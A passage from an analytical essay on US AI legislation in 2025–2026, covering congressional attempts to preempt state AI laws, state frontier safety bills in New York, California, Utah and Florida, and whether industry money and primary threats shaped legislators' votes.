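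The two sides are partly talking about different laws. The patchwork argument is strongest for rules on developing the most advanced models, since a company cannot easily train a separate version for each state. It is weaker for rules on how people use AI, because businesses already follow different state laws on insurance, hiring and consumer fraud. Even for development rules, New York amended its law in December 2025 to bring it closer to California's, so states differed less than the idea of 50 separate sets of rules suggests.

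Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group concerned with safety, offered a useful test in 2026: a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The later proposals can be compared on that basis:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Length | Federal rules in return | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI regulation | 10 years | None | 215–214 on the whole package |
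| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | The same, with conditional exemptions, in states taking the money | 5 years | None | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Safety plans, audits, fines | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic risk | 3 years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | None |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stronger | Not applicable | Safety plans, outside checks, emergency powers | None |

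### The defense bill and the president's order

Within five months of the 99 to 1 vote, Republicans were again circulating language to override state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered putting it into the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to adopt a single federal standard.

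Unlike the party-line tax package, a defense bill ordinarily needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could insist on leaving out the override clause. Several Republicans also objected. Leaders left it out of the final text in December, and no member of either chamber had to vote on it.

On December 11, 2025, Trump bypassed Congress and signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had passed them. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on courts, on state officials' fear of losing money, and on Congress. But it let Republican members of Congress support the president's aim without voting for it.

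### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first detailed bipartisan proposal to override state AI laws, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California and Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined them. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

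In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost them up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which the draft did not distinguish from overriding them, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

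Obernolte and Trahan had offered each side something it wanted, but the draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of super PACs, said the draft turned the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. He was speaking as president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

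In late July the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would make bigger developers meet stricter requirements, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would override state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules covered, and leave states free to act on children's safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

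The change shows that the scope of an override is negotiable. An organization that opposed overriding all state rules on development could accept a narrower version, and some legislators may feel the same way. A single yes-or-no vote on preemption, like the one in July 2025, would not show that.

### September 2026: a stalemate and a 417 to 3 vote

In September, warnings from AI companies themselves put AI at the center of Congress's work for a few weeks, but no bill reached the floor. Trump called the concern a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

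Senate Republicans were less united. The majority leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, though he doubted it would get any traction. The Republican whip, John Barrasso, did not see a proposal that would get a vote. Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible session to consider AI bills but wondered whether Democrats would agree to one. Cantwell, whose agreement Cruz would probably need, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Thune could decide whether to schedule any of these bills. When Republican senators met for their weekly lunch on September 15, several said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

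The next day the House did vote on a bill related to AI, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerned who should pay for the power lines and plants that data centers need. It passed by 417 to 3 under suspension of the rules, with only the progressive Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez voting no. Its sponsors, the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans and the Florida Democrat Kathy Castor, were among their parties' most endangered members, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Republicans in close races had pressed their leaders to hold the vote, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026).

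The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider a standard under which large customers cover the costs of the new power plants and grid upgrades they need. States could reject the standard, so the bill would not itself make any data center pay anything. It would turn into law parts of a voluntary White House pledge that large cloud companies had already signed. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) nevertheless presented the vote as making companies responsible for their own electricity and infrastructure costs.

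The main firms affected had agreed to the principle and the bill did not compel them to follow it, so members who voted yes were not opposing the tech industry. The American Iron and Steel Institute objected when the bill covered every large user of power, but dropped its objection after the House Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed the bill to data centers. The committee had approved it 52 to 0. Progressives complained that the bill did too little, so the three votes against it do not appear to have been cast in support of the firms.

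The vote is better evidence of what members feared. In an August poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 65 percent of Americans, including 52 percent of Republicans, said they would oppose an AI data center in their community. The bill gave 417 members an easy way to show concern, and it cost the companies very little. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would largely reinforce what states were already doing. Sponsoring the bill did not save Evans or Jon Husted, who had sponsored the Senate version. Both lost in November's national swing to the Democrats.

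During the debate, Scalise praised the idea of letting "locals make the choice" about data centers. Ten months earlier, he had been looking for a way to stop states from regulating AI. Both positions suited the firms, which wanted freedom from state AI laws and could accept states deciding on electricity rates. Both also suited a leader who had to protect Republicans in close races, so the votes don't show whether industry interests or electoral ones explain his positions.

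### The November outline

On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of a stricter bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, set civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

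Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. This Congress ends on January 3, so they will almost certainly have to introduce the bill under the new Democratic majority. The AI companies will probably resist its treatment of state law. Even Anthropic, which gave money to the Public First network, asked in October for a federal law that would override some state rules.

### The members who crossed over

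These are the main Republicans who resisted an override and the main Democrats who accepted one, with their electoral position when they acted:

| Member | What the member did | Seat and next election |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) | Led the amendment to strike the ban | Reelected in 2024 by nearly 30 points; soon to run for governor |
| Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) | Opposed the ban | Reelected in 2024 by about 14 points |
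| Susan Collins (R-Maine) | Cosponsored the amendment | Competitive seat, up in 2026 |
| Lisa Murkowski (R-Alaska) | Cosponsored the amendment | Not up until 2028, in a top-four primary |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene (R-Georgia) | Voted for the package, then opposed the ban | Safe seat, primary due in May 2026 |
| Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) | Backed the outline that keeps stronger state laws | Won her 2024 primary by 176 votes; 2026 elections already over |
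| Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) | Wrote the three-year override with Obernolte | Safe seat, primary three months away |
| Suhas Subramanyam (D-Virginia) | Joined the June draft | Won by about 5 points in 2024, primary still ahead |
| Scott Peters (D-California) | Joined the June draft | Safe seat, primary two days earlier |

Three of the four Republican senators were years away from their next Senate primary, and the fourth, Collins, was more at risk in Maine's general election than in a primary. This fits the idea that members defy their party when a primary is distant, but Cruz, who wrote the ban, had also won reelection in 2024. State interests better explain Blackburn's position. Nashville's musicians wanted to keep the ELVIS Act, and she doubted the wording of an agreement written largely to satisfy them and withdrew from it. She did not oppose every override, and in 2026 she negotiated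 with the White House over combining one with her children's safety bill.

In November 2025 Trump withdrew his endorsement of Greene and promised to support a primary challenger, and she resigned from Congress in January. Their most prominent quarrel was over the Epstein files, so her case is weak evidence of what happens to legislators who oppose him on AI. Maloy knew how dangerous a primary could be, and her state had already clashed with the White House over an AI transparency bill. She put her name to the outline when the next primary was about a year and a half away. The timing is consistent with caution about a primary, but the wave of concern about AI safety that fall would also explain it.

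Contributions do not explain why Blackburn and Cruz differed. Both sat on the Senate Commerce and Judiciary committees, where almost every member had received money from large tech firms' PACs or lobbyists in the 2020 cycle. Fear of an AI super PAC cannot explain the July 2025 votes either, because the super PAC Leading the Future did not launch until August. A conservative AI group did support Collins, but more than a year after she cosponsored the amendment.

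Trahan, Subramanyam and Peters only partly sided with the industry. They offered firms the override they wanted, but attached audits and large fines that industry groups disliked. By Rouhandeh's count of the 2026 campaign, none of them had received more than $1 million from groups that promote AI. Subramanyam had a local interest because his district includes much of Loudoun County, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. However, the draft dealt with AI development and would not have changed local decisions about where to build data centers.

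The most visible pressure on Trahan came from opponents of the override, who advertised in her state ahead of her primary. She kept working on the bill and narrowed the override, possibly in response to the advertisements or to advice from groups like Public Knowledge. Her party's leaders did not disown her, and in September the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited her work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. In January his party will decide which AI bills reach the House floor, including whether to advance Trahan's limited override or Jacobs's outline, which has no override.

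## State legislators who voted for AI laws

Neither chamber of Congress has held a floor vote on binding safety rules for AI developers, but several state legislatures have. State legislators faced many of the same pressures as members of Congress, from firms, leaders and the president, but their conditions differed in ways that help the comparison.

A state bill is more likely to get a recorded vote once it leaves committee, although most bills never leave. About 96 percent of New York's bills die because no committee puts them on its agenda, according to the New York State Assembly (2026). Before the 2026 elections, a single party held the governorship and both chambers in more than three-quarters of the states, so the important disputes were often within that party. State legislative campaigns also cost less than congressional ones. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex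 Bores in one congressional primary. If a serious state legislative campaign cost $200,000, a hypothetical but plausible figure, the same money would pay for 40 of them.

The governor matters most, because legislators who expect the governor to veto or soften a bill can vote for it at little risk. Senators could likewise vote for the children's safety bill while the House was blocking it.

### New York's RAISE Act

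The RAISE Act had support from both parties. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists 17 sponsors in the state Senate, including the Republicans George Borrello and Tony Palumbo. On June 12, 2025, the Rules Committee sent the bill to the floor, and the Senate passed it 58 to 1 the same day, according to the transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025).

The only senator to speak on the RAISE Act was its sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, who cited a New York Times article by Anthropic's chief executive in support of safety plans. Senators spent much longer that day arguing about a $13 million loan to the small city of Dunkirk, which passed 38 to 21 with all 21 Republicans present opposed. The same number of senators voted on both bills, so the RAISE Act probably passed with the votes of 37 Democrats and 21 Republicans, with one Democrat opposed.

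That Democrat was Jeremy Cooney of Rochester, who did not explain his vote. But FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists him among 51 senators who voted for the New York AI Act, a separate bill on transparency and discrimination.

The Assembly also passed the RAISE Act, despite what City & State's *Albany Agenda* (2025) called "intense, last-minute lobbying by billionaire-backed tech companies". The New York AI Act passed the Senate but died in the Assembly. Lobbying may have contributed, but the bill could also have run out of time at the crowded end of the session.

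The firms had another chance with Governor Kathy Hochul. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the legislature can wait months before sending her a bill, and that she can negotiate changes in return for her signature. She approved the RAISE Act on December 19, six months after the vote, in exchange for amendments.

The bill legislators passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

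Hochul gave the industry only part of what it wanted. The amended law kept the duties to report incidents and publish safety plans. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, it also creates an enforcement office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. California's law has no such office. Hochul signed despite President Trump's order against state AI laws, issued eight days earlier. But the law is weaker than the bill the 58 senators voted for, and none of them had to vote for lower fines when they passed it.

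### California's two bills

California's legislature took up the subject first. SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued them.

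OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. In August 2024, Wiener amended it to remove criminal penalties for false safety statements, drop a proposed state agency and limit when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported the bill.

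The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 to 1, then passed the amended text in August by 30 to 9. The lobbying campaign may not account for all eight additional no votes, because seven of the 40 senators had not voted in May. A bill in California needs a majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, and some of the August opponents may already have opposed the bill in May. Democrats held 31 seats by August, ten more than the 21 votes needed, and the final tally was close to the balance between the parties.

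Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Eight of his fellow California Democrats in the U.S. House had asked him to veto the bill. They included Zoe Lofgren, Lou Correa and Ami Bera, who had voted against the 2022 package on merger fees, and Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who had voted for it. Nancy Pelosi separately called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

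Newsom may have been persuaded by the argument, by the industry or by his colleagues. He also had reasons to be careful with companies that pay a large share of California's taxes. He still appointed a group of experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, partly on their report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not impose a general duty to prevent catastrophes or require audits.

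Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while trade groups still opposed it. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 to 8 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which had passed the Senate by almost the same vote. The Senate votes alone therefore don't show what the industry won between 2024 and 2025.

The timing also weakens the case for deterrence. In August 2025, Leading the Future named California as one of its first targets, and Meta announced a super PAC for the state's elections. Legislators still passed SB 53 a few weeks later. But the bill required much less of the firms than SB 1047 did, so legislators had less reason to expect punishment for it.

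### Republican resistance in Utah and Florida

Republican legislators who want AI laws also face opposition from a president of their own party. In 2026, Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, proposed a bill requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. A state House committee approved it. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a short memo that it was categorically opposed to the bill, which it called "unfixable." The legislative session ended without a floor vote on the bill.

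The source of the pressure is unusually clear in this case because the White House sent a written objection to a party leader. It is less clear that the memo caused the bill to fail, since many bills run out of time in Utah's short session and some legislators had their own doubts. The industry also wanted the bill to fail, but the visible pressure came from the memo.

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis asked for an "AI bill of rights" that would, among other things, require parental consent before children could use companion chatbots. The state Senate passed it in March 2026 by 35 to 2. Republicans held 28 of the chamber's 40 seats after the 2024 elections, so at least 23 of the yes votes must have come from senators elected as Republicans. The House never voted on it. Its speaker, Daniel Perez, said regulating AI was a job for the federal government, which was also Trump's position.

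Technology trade groups also opposed the Florida bill. But DeSantis and Perez had been fighting over other subjects for more than a year, and Perez may have welcomed a reason to refuse the governor. Whatever his motive, the outcome spared House Republicans from choosing between the governor and the president.

Trump opposed state AI laws in both New York and Florida, but both state senates voted for one almost unanimously. New York's Democratic governor could ignore him, while Florida's Republican House speaker had reason to agree with him. Presidential pressure therefore seems to work through a legislator's own party, as it did against Thomas Massie, though Trump did not need to threaten anyone with a primary in either state.

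### Where the industry got its way

These six bills show how little of the outcome depended on recorded floor votes:

| Bill | Recorded floor vote in the state Senate | Who decided the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 32–1, then 30–9 | Governor | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 29–8 | Governor, after a narrower draft | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 58–1 | Governor | Law, with weaker penalties |
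| New York AI Act (2025) | 51 in favor | Assembly | Died |
| Utah transparency bill (2026) | None | Legislative leaders, after a White House memo | Died |
| Florida AI bill of rights (2026) | 35–2 | House speaker | Died |

No chamber defeated any of these bills in a floor vote. The firms got amendments, a veto or inaction, each of which a handful of people could deliver. Ordinary legislators' fear of a primary is hard to square with these results, because nearly all of them voted against what the industry wanted whenever they had the chance. Pressure on leaders and governors fits better, but the table covers only bills that drew national attention, and it would omit any bill that firms persuaded a sponsor not to write.

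The lopsided votes may also be partly position-taking. A New York senator who thought the $30 million fine was too high could vote yes in June and leave Hochul to negotiate it down.

### Money in state races

Most of the easily traceable AI money went to congressional races. AI super PACs also tried to influence some state contests, as Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, but federal totals exclude that spending. Committees generally disclose it to state agencies, under rules that vary by state, so it is much harder to add up.

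In 2025 Meta set up one committee to spend on state politics in California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for the rest of the country. It later added Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats in Illinois. By February 2026 it had set aside $65 million for the four committees. At a hypothetical $200,000 a race, that would be enough for 325 legislative campaigns.

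Meta supported Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois, the parties that control those states' legislatures, which suggests that it wanted to back whichever party would write the laws. This resembles the strategy of paying likely winners in Chamon and Kaplan's model, so, as with Fairshake, its candidates' victories are a poor measure of its influence.

Legislators' later actions would be a better measure. Representative Lori Trahan's office counted Illinois among the states with a frontier safety law by June 2026, so Meta's support for friendly Democrats there did not prevent one. Meta may have cared more about other issues, such as which company has to check users' ages, on which it disagrees with Apple and Google. A researcher could compare how legislators with and without Meta's support voted on age-checking bills in 2027, but would have to account for Meta having chosen people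 who already agreed with it.

New York legislators also kept passing AI bills after Leading the Future began spending against Bores in November 2025. In the 2026 session, both chambers passed a bill by Gounardes and Bores that would make developers disclose what data they train their models on. Industry lobbyists had targeted the same bill a year earlier, according to Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). Legislators also passed one requiring news organizations to disclose their use of AI. Neither vote shows that other members were willing to lead on rules for developers, since the first bill had the same two sponsors as the RAISE Act and the second mainly concerned publishers.

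### Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress

Wiener is the closest comparison to Bores. Both wrote a state law on frontier AI, and both ran in 2026 for an open House seat in a heavily Democratic city. Pelosi's retirement opened San Francisco's House seat for the first time in nearly four decades, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

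In November, Wiener faced Connie Chan, a city supervisor endorsed by Pelosi. The first results put him ahead 57 percent to 43 with 29 percent of the vote counted (Gilman and Zhou, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*, 2026). He won, according to CBS News (*San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

Wiener, who sponsored two bills that much of the industry had fought, won in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The result does not show that the bills helped him. He had represented San Francisco in the state Senate since 2016 and was well known for his housing laws, while Bores was a little-known assemblyman. Wiener also ran under California's top-two system, while Bores had to win a party primary. AI money was concentrated on the Manhattan race rather than the one in San Francisco.

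Pelosi, who had opposed Wiener's SB 1047, endorsed Chan over him. This isn't clear evidence that she was punishing him for the bill, since a local endorsement can have many motives and Wiener had waited years to run for her seat.

### Did sponsors lose votes?

Three lead sponsors of well-known AI bills sought higher office in 2026. Wiener won, Fiefia won his party's nomination for the Utah state senate, and Bores lost by four points. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, is the first co-sponsor listed on the New York State Assembly page for the RAISE Act, so Manhattan voters could not have rejected the bill by choosing one leading candidate over the other.

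Three races are too few to tell whether sponsoring an AI law loses a candidate votes. If sponsorship cut a candidate's chance of winning from 60 percent to 40, sponsors would still win at least two races out of three about 35 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent if it made no difference. Telling those two possibilities apart reliably would take around 50 similar races, and these three are not similar: one is for a safe Republican seat in Utah, one is for an open seat in Manhattan, and one is between two Democrats in San Francisco.

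The RAISE Act had 17 sponsors in the Senate and 18 in the Assembly, but only Bores became a national target. Comparing the other sponsors' election results with those of similar colleagues who did not sponsor the bill would be a fairer test than his case alone of whether voters punish support for AI laws. It would still miss legislators who saw what happened to Bores and decided not to write such bills themselves.
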